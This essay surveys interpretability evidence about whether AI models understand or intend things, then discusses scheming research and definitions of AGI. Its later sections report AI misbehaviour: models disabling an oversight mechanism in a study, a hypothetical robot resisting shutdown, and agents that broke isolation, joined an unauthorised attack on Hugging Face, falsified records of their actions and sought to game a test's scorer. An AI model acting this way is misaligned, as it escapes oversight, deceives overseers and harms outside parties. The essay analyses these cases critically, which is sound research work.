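The probe with 1,000 hidden units was almost as accurate on random labels as on grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing the two accuracies can also reverse a conclusion about which layer represents grammar better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on grammar using ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than its second (96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on grammar and on random labels was larger for the second layer (31.4 points) than for the first (26.0). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

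*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels imitate grammar poorly. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in Hewitt and Liang's version each word keeps one label everywhere, so a probe does best by simply memorising the labels. A small difference between the scores on real and random labels therefore does not prove that the probe memorised the real ones too. The objection is only to this choice of comparison, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still presents random labels as a standard check.

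### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A probe tests for information that someone has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, instead produce thousands of candidate features for researchers to interpret. There are too many to check by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature. They then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

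In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia language models and to copies with randomized weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. A good score is therefore about equally likely whether or not a feature reflects something the model has learned, so it hardly changes the odds that the feature does.

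Random networks can produce such features because they preserve some of their input's structure. If the word "bridge" always enters the network as the same vector, even random weights will turn it into a recognisable pattern. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random copies mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores fail to show the difference between trained and random models, not that there is no difference. A feature that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to photographs of it, is much harder to attribute to random weights.

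In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each data point combined about 20 of these features, and some features were far more common than others. The autoencoders reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

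They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These did about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. But parts held "near random" still had a lot of room to learn. In one version, training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The results are a reason to distrust average scores, but they matter less for a feature that researchers have tested individually.

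### When changing a state misleads

A model might not use all the information it contains. If two of its internal states always rise and fall together, observation alone can't show which one affects the output. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a set of small image-reading networks. For any explanation an observer chooses, some network fits all the observations but contradicts the explanation on at least 36% of interventions, no matter how many observations there are. Researchers therefore have to change a state and see whether the output changes.

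But changing a network's insides can put it into a state it never enters on its own, as happened when researchers strengthened Claude's bridge feature. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common kinds of intervention push networks outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. Otherwise, the experiment may produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses.

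To test how easily this could happen, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary test prompts. An automated search then looked for an internal direction that controlled whether a model continued a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she". With the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Someone who saw only the successes would have concluded that the search had found how the model keeps track of gender.

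Such errors may be less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of an abnormal pathway in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when they barred the search from using the direction already known to work. Their method is also unreliable when every part of a pathway stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule out the problem.

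Interventions can also create a connection that the model lacks. If an electrician wired a car's fuel gauge to its steering so that the car turned left whenever the tank was low, this would not show that the car normally steers by its fuel level. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that searching for internal states can create the same kind of connection. They looked for a state in a small Pythia model that would make verbs singular after "man" and plural after "woman". The model follows no such rule, but the search succeeded by combining a direction that differed between men and women with an unrelated direction that could make verbs plural.

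A search inside a model can seem to confirm a plausible rule that the model doesn't use. To add 27 and 64, people are taught to add 7 and 4, carry the one, and get 91. With 18 and 11, there is nothing to carry. If Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, uses this method, then copying its "nothing to carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a pair of directions in the model's activations that let them make this kind of change. But when they removed both directions, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This doesn't quite prove that the directions were unused, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. However, the search could also make the carry state change answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of carrying would do.

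### One behaviour, many explanations

Different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit.

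They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, making 45,543 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

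These numbers are partly due to a lenient test. A circuit passed if it worked when separated from the rest of the network, which does not show that the whole network relied on it. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from networks this small may not apply to language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They add that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

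Whether rival explanations of a model matter for questions about understanding depends on how they differ. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so a network that stored the four answers would do as well as one that followed a rule. With addition, a network that only stored answers would fail on new sums. New problems can usually help to decide between two explanations that disagree about whether a model has a general method. The difference matters little if they disagree only about which of two general methods it uses, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

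A more radical problem concerns how researchers match an algorithm to a network. They need a mapping from the network's activity to the steps of the algorithm, and they must decide how complicated to let it be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then identify the input, work out the algorithm's answer itself, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer, so a perfect match doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm.

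Sutter and colleagues also tried this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With powerful mappings, they matched it perfectly to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear mappings, which can only rotate the space of activity before reading off directions, came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained.

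Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in philosophy. He argued that, with a liberal enough mapping, every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple type. The usual response is to restrict the mappings, and interpretability researchers mostly allow only linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with non-linear representations but no known case in which a pretrained large language model uses one in this way. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default, but the false carry state shows that even they need checking. Researchers can check a result by applying the same method to an untrained network. If they find the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network is very weak evidence that the trained network carries it out.

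### When does a state represent something?

If all these checks succeed, researchers know that a state carries information and affects the output. Philosophers have asked what more it takes for the state to *represent* something. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any system that predicts a complicated process well will have states that correlate with the causes of that process. Such a correlation is not enough for a state to be about the Golden Gate Bridge in the way that a person's concept is.

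Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for a state of a language model to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. In Othello, for example, the state for a square might indicate black when the disc is white, and the model might then make a move that would have been legal if the disc were black. Such mistakes help show that the state represents the disc's colour rather than something that usually goes with it.

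Beckmann and Queloz report that Iwan Williams also requires a state to help explain the system's success. They think the experiment with the bridge feature suggests that it meets this requirement, because strengthening it changed what Claude said. But the change made Claude claim to be a bridge, which is a failure. A better test of whether the feature explains Claude's success would be to weaken it and see whether Claude gets worse at answering questions about the bridge.

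Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a stricter standard for states that represent beliefs. Besides being accurate and used by the model, such states should be coherent, and the same kind of state should work across different subjects. Coherence requires, for example, that a state marking "Paris is in France" as true also mark "Paris is not in France" as false. In earlier work, they found that probes trained to detect whether a model represented statements as true often failed on statements with "not" added. The probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training examples.

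Meeting these conditions would not settle whether a model understands. Researchers know in great detail how a small network does clock arithmetic, but whether it understands depends on which account of understanding is used, and no further measurement of the network would show which account is right. Huili Chen et al. note that accounts based on knowledge are hard to extend to machines, because philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. Chen et al. suggest requiring representations with the right causal or explanatory content instead, but someone must then decide which content is right.

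Brain research has not produced an agreed inner marker of understanding to look for in machines. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported that the brain gives a distinctive electrical response, now called the N400, when a sentence ends in a word that makes no sense, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". The N400 helps researchers study how people process meaning, but it does not show whether someone understands a subject. Researchers also learned what it indicates by comparing sentences that people already found sensible or odd.

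### Is mechanistic evidence really independent of behaviour?

Findings about AI models resemble the N400 in this respect. Researchers identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, train probes on labels people supply, and judge an intervention by what the model does next. When they replaced Claude's Texas features with those for California, they knew the swap had worked because the model answered "Sacramento". If behaviour is a poor guide to what happens inside a machine, insisting on mechanistic evidence that depends on behaviour may seem circular.

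Using a model's behaviour to support findings about its insides is mostly not circular. The answer "Sacramento" is evidence that the replaced features affect which capital the model names, and this conclusion doesn't assume that the model understands geography. The first people to make thermometers had to check them against what felt hot or cold, but people later used thermometers to correct those feelings. A cellar, for example, can feel warm in winter and cool in summer while its temperature hardly changes. Researchers can likewise use a model's behaviour to identify a mechanism and then use the mechanism to correct their first impression of the behaviour.

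Researchers risk circular reasoning when they decide which mechanisms amount to understanding. One way to decide is to study systems that understand and see what they have in common inside. But researchers would first have to identify those systems, and with people we do this by what they say and do. A rule requiring internal evidence for every attribution of understanding would therefore exclude the examples needed to apply it.

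Defenders of the strict requirement can avoid circularity by applying the requirement only to machines and judging people by their behaviour. They could also argue for which mechanisms matter, as Block did when he excluded the lookup-table machine. But both replies need support from outside interpretability. Defenders have to explain why machines should meet a different standard, or defend an account of understanding that specifies which mechanisms count.

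### What the strict requirement would demand today

Keller and Eisenmann judge in their review that interpretability is still far from explaining everything language models can do. If attributing understanding requires evidence from a model's insides, then almost every such attribution to a current commercial model is unjustified. This does not refute the requirement, since people may be making claims they cannot support. But its defenders have to say how much evidence they want. If they want a complete explanation with no competing alternatives, nobody has one for any large language model, and Méloux and colleagues could not find one even for networks with a handful of neurons.

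They might instead accept a well-tested finding about one mechanism. The experiment with Texas and California is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku took an intermediate step when answering a question about Dallas. It does not establish that the model does the same for Chicago, or for rivers and the countries they flow through. Tracing the model's activity for every new question would be very slow, so in practice researchers would trace a few more and test the rest by checking the model's answers. Even someone who accepts the strict requirement would therefore have to rely on behaviour for most cases.

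The same standards apply to people who use mechanistic findings to *deny* that a model understands. The claim that a model does arithmetic with a collection of rough rules also depends on finding the right parts, changing them without creating misleading effects, and considering other explanations. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence for it covers only the models and kinds of arithmetic problem they studied. A sceptic who extends it to all language models, or to all mathematics, is generalising from a few cases.

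## What would show that an AI system intends something?

To intend something is to mean to do it or bring it about. Philosophers use a confusingly similar word, *intentionality*, for something much broader, the way a mental state can be about something. The belief that it is raining is about the rain, and so are the hope that it will stop and the fear that it won't, but none of these is an intention. If a model's internal Othello board represents the discs, that board has intentionality, but this does not show that the model intends to win.

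Intending a result is also different from causing it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Bob who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew it would, but that was not why he lit it. When an AI system does damage, the damage alone is not enough to establish whether it was the goal of the action, like the insurance money, or a side effect, like the loss of the car.

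### Acting for a reason and keeping to a plan

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that people act intentionally when it makes sense to ask them "Why?" and expect a reason. Someone pumping water might answer that they are filling the tank. If asked why they are making the pump squeak, they might say they hadn't noticed, which would mean they weren't doing it intentionally.

Donald Davidson added that the reason must cause the action, but he saw that this is not quite enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he has not dropped the man intentionally. Someone watching could not tell from that moment alone whether he meant to let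 go, though they might learn a lot from whether he then grabbed for the rope.

Michael Bratman was more interested in intentions about the future. If you have decided to go to Boston on Thursday, you look up trains, turn down invitations that clash, and don't reopen the question every morning. You might want to go to Boston without doing any of this. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment to a plan, so evidence that an AI system intends something would be that it sticks to its aims and adjusts its other choices to fit them.

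### Would it still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward and colleagues turn the idea of acting for a reason into a test. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome o with an action a if there is another action a′ such that

value of a ≤ value of a′ with o guaranteed

where the values are the agent's own. Suppose the insurer would pay Bob £10,000 for a garage worth £3,000 to him, and that he doesn't care about Alice's car. Burning the garage is then worth £7,000 to him.

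| What will happen whatever Bob does | Value of burning | Value of not burning | What Bob does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | £7,000 | £0 | Burns the garage |
| Something destroys Alice's car | £7,000 | £0 | Burns the garage |
| The insurer pays | £7,000 | £10,000 | Leaves it alone |

Bob would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were guaranteed the money, so he did intend to get the money. The test also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off only so that it can finish fetching coffee would stop resisting if nobody could switch it off, so it intends to stay on.

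People often have several reasons for doing something. Suppose Alice gives £100 to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her tax, and each benefit is worth £60 to her. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits whether or not she gave, she would still give, because the other two are worth £120. If she were guaranteed any two, she would not, because the third is worth only £60. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would change the decision if they were guaranteed. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not.

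We usually don't know what an AI system values or believes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which depends only on whether the system changes what it does once an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions give the same result for a system that chooses the best option in all circumstances and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

They apply this version to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. One trained program ran to the right even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain what the program did, although it had seemed to be trying to get it. A program trained with the coin in different places stopped running to the end once it had the coin, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

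In another demonstration, GPT-4 had the goal of getting a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but dropped the hints when the user said "banana" without help. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to any mention of fruit.

The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test would suggest that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An examiner could begin to distinguish these explanations by asking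 GPT-4 what the French text describes before asking it to translate.

The behavioural version is also very easy to satisfy. A thermostat leaves the heating off if a log fire is already warming the room, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent. A thermostat fits that description poorly, because it has only one way to warm the room and cannot try another if the boiler breaks.

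### Do language models have stable aims?

Whether a language model is more like the thermostat or the traveller to Boston depends on how consistently it pursues any goal. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate this question from whether models represent the world. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong, partly because of the work on Othello. But beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. On a view they take from Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So a model could represent much about the world and still behave too inconsistently to want anything.

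They do not think it matters much that language models mostly produce text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They worry more that a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies that might be developed. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior.

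The first reply is more promising, because an intention only needs to last as long as the task. The second risks explaining any output, since almost anything a chatbot writes might please someone. It would become testable if it predicted what a model would do when telling the truth would displease the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of the Ultimatum Game as evidence of planning. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the recipient. The higher offers might be strategic, but they might also reflect the same sensitivity to earlier text that Goldstein and Levinstein count as a problem. We would need to know whether the offers served any goal to tell which explanation is right.

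Agents built on language models provide better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents split a large job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. An interpretationist, who attributes whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of behaviour, can easily describe this behaviour in terms of intentions. It also seems to fit Bratman's account of intention.

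In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test began exchanging messages, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents divided up work and agreed on rules for who could change what. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another looked for a precedent, announced that it would take over unless someone objected, and then did. The rules sometimes broke down, but this behaviour would be hard to describe without mentioning plans.

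The agents of 2026 weaken the objection that models cannot keep an aim for long, but they do not show whether those aims would survive a different prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open, partly because training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour without a clear order of priority. They also stress that agents start each session afresh, though agents that save notes for their successors, as some did in July, partly overcome this limit.

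### Are an agent's goals only borrowed?

Another difficulty, which Goldstein and Levinstein raise, is that a user sets the agent's goal, so the desires we attribute to it are "parasitic on explicit instructions". One might conclude that the intention to fix a program belongs to the user, and that the agent is only a tool for carrying it out.

But people often take their goals from others. A caterer hired to organise your party intends it to go well, even though the party was your idea. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss an agent in a simulated town that was given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in its initial description. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it counts as wanting the party on theories that define desire by dispositions to act or by what makes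 the best sense of behaviour, because its actions fit that goal and would be very hard to explain without it. On such theories, it need not matter that the goal came from someone else. Ward's test does not depend on where a goal came from either, so by that test GPT-4 can intend to make someone say "banana" as a result of being told to do so.

A defender of the objection can reply that the caterer also has goals of their own, such as earning a living, and would refuse some requests. A system that will pursue whatever goal it receives does differ from the caterer in this way, which is a reason to doubt that it has lasting aims. It may still have intentions while it works, because unlike a hammer, it can find another way to reach its goal when the first one fails.

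The July incident also shows that agents can pursue aims their users never gave them. The instructions restricted how the agents could solve their tasks, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not allowed. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for other agents. The agents may have acquired these aims from each other or from training, since they were sending one another assignments, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. But that origin would not show that the aims weren't their own, since the same reasoning would rule out most human aims.

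### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Evidence from a system's internals could show whether it has settled on an aim before it acts. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green", even though that word did not rhyme.

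The early state therefore influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, much as deciding on Boston influences which train you look up. The model did not simply write a line and look for a rhyme when it reached the end. However, the plan was very short, and the experiment does not settle whether the state was an intention. A language model writes by predicting what comes next, so the state may have been an expectation, like that of a person who reads the poem and expects "rabbit" without intending anything.

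In an example from Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both have butter on them and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in his shopping, while the detective's is in his list. One could test the model similarly by forcing an unexpected word into the middle of its line. If the model's state works like the detective's list, it should change to represent a more likely ending. If it works like the shopper's, the model should choose its next words to get back to "rabbit" where it can.

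### Telling a goal from a belief

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should look for distinctions between *propositional attitudes*, which are stances towards something that could be true or false. For example, a person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Researchers who find that the concept of war is active inside a system still can't tell whether the system believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one. Finding a second active concept may not be enough either, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

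Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, an ongoing record of a system's most relevant attitudes. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, an article about the proposal, gives a sample log from a chess game. It lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A reader of such a log could see what goal a move served.

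Nobody can yet produce such a log. According to The Decoder, probes mostly find states that resemble beliefs, such as where the pieces are on a board, while sparse autoencoders find concepts but not usually whole propositions. Written reasoning can mention goals, but models often give false accounts of how they reached an answer. The proposal therefore helps mainly by clarifying what a finding would have to show. For example, a claim that a model has a harmful goal needs evidence about the model's attitude as well as the subject of that attitude.

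Chalmers does not think a system needs a mind to have goals in a broad sense. His example is a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. On this view, researchers can look for goals without first settling whether machines have minds, but finding a goal would not by itself show that a system intends things as people do.

### Scheming and the apes that learned to sign

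The most disputed claims about intention in AI systems are accusations of *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers do not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) break this accusation into several claims, including that the system has such goals, that it will pursue them without instructions to do so, and that it knows people would object and hides what it is doing. A model that deceives when told to has shown that it can deceive, but not that it is inclined to.

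Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. This looked like a new compound word, but she could also have been naming the water and then the bird. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often sensible combinations would occur by chance. Some of them had raised the animals like their own children. When Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

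The comparison is fair for some of the experiments. In one well-known study, researchers gave models a goal, told them that "nothing else matters", and then let them find out that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that they could recognise and take such a step, but the instruction may have worked like a trainer's prompting. A useful control would keep the conflict between the models' goal and the developers' wishes but leave out the instruction that nothing else matters.

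Another study gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. They often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. These omissions may not be deceptive, though some people have read them that way. Claude also gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, describing the textbook method, and that error can be explained without assuming it was hiding anything. To support a claim of deception, researchers would have to show that whether a model mentions the hint depends on who will read its reasoning.

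Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems could scheme, since training can reward the wrong goal and models learn from text that contains many examples of human deceit. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

### Why did the agents join the attack?

The attack on Hugging Face is different because nobody staged it to see whether models would scheme. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The investigators used an AI model to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive, and the table omits one technical motive.

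| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the system that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the written reasoning might not reflect what drove the agents. But the agents' behavior fits the most common motive. Many could already produce the answer their task required, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject it because of how they had obtained it. If they had only wanted to have the answer, they could have stopped there. This comes close to Ward's test, with the outcome already secured, and suggests that they wanted an answer the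 scoring system would accept.

There is also some reason to think the agents were not writing their reasoning for show, because they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another refused to join. A third asked the group whether it could email a real person to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. So the agents' behaviour sometimes depended on what they judged acceptable, although these judgments rarely stopped them.

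The evidence that the agents wanted to help one another is more mixed. Some set up ways of gathering information that would reach the others only after their own run had ended, so they could not have benefited themselves. But others thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose by the sacrifice, and some were under pressure from agents giving out assignments.

None of this shows that the agents had a general plan to deceive people. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by humans rather than by automatic checks. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of this analysis, but that model was also involved in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The ape researchers had a similar problem when they interpreted the signing of animals they had raised.

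OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, so METR could not question it, and the most direct experiment was impossible. Researchers could instead tell similar agents in a safe simulation exactly how the test is scored, and see whether they still join an attack. If the agents stopped attacking, that would be strong evidence that they had been doing it to learn how the test was scored. If they continued, that aim would be a poor explanation of their behaviour, however often they had stated it in their reasoning.

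## How do popular definitions of AGI compare with accounts of understanding?

Public arguments about whether machines understand often turn into arguments about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People disagree about which abilities count and how to measure them, and the choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

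### Doing the work that people are paid for

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would mean comparing machines with people at real jobs. But "most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the money people earn, and these readings could give different answers. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but require only human-level performance and do not emphasize autonomy.

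Which work is valuable also changes over time. In 1800 most people in the world worked on farms, so under OpenAI's definition a fleet of self-driving farm machines might have qualified as AGI then, even if it couldn't read. The definition is useful for thinking about jobs and wages, but it has no particular connection with understanding.

A lot of money can depend on when AGI arrives. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an agreement that let Microsoft keep certain rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that a definition from a company that profits from a particular verdict may be correct but is less suitable as a public standard. By April 2026 OpenAI was giving AGI less emphasis, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals.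 Here's what's changing* (2026).

### Levels of performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI". Their first principle is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system can qualify without thinking or understanding as people do. They rate how well a system performs and how general it is separately. The levels of performance are:

- *Emerging*: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
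- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- *Expert*: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- *Virtuoso*: at least as good as the top 1%
- *Superhuman*: better than everyone

To reach a given level of AGI, a system must perform at that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed the language models of the time as Emerging AGI. Aguilera Briones explains that what most people had previously meant by AGI corresponds to Competent AGI, which no public system had reached. This standard is demanding even for people. For example, an excellent physicist who speaks only one language cannot translate as well as the median skilled translator.

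### Ten abilities and a score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues defined AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based a test for it on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which of people's test scores tend to rise and fall together. The test covers ten abilities, each worth ten points divided among narrower skills, and the total is the system's AGI score.

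| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of information while using it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering something from last week | 0 | 0 |
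| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting pictures and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Adding the scores can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%, even though it would forget each conversation as soon as it ended. The theory behind the list also describes how abilities go together in people, and Queloz and Beckmann gave reasons to doubt that the same pattern holds in language models.

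Hendrycks and colleagues care somewhat about how a system gets its results. They warn that developers can disguise a missing ability with a workaround, such as putting large amounts of old text into a model's prompt in place of long-term memory. But they object mainly because such workarounds are inefficient and break down on longer tasks, which someone could discover by testing the system for longer.

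### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. They held that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Commenting on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls theirs the best case he knows of for the idea of universal intelligence. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

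where π is the agent, and the sum includes every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the first, 0.2 in the second and nothing in the third would score

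(0.9 × 1/4) + (0.2 × 1/8) = 0.25

An agent that was perfect in the third and earned nothing elsewhere would score only about 0.001, so excelling at one complicated game adds very little to the score.

Nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, since an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a theoretical standard more than a practical test.

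### Learning a lot from a little

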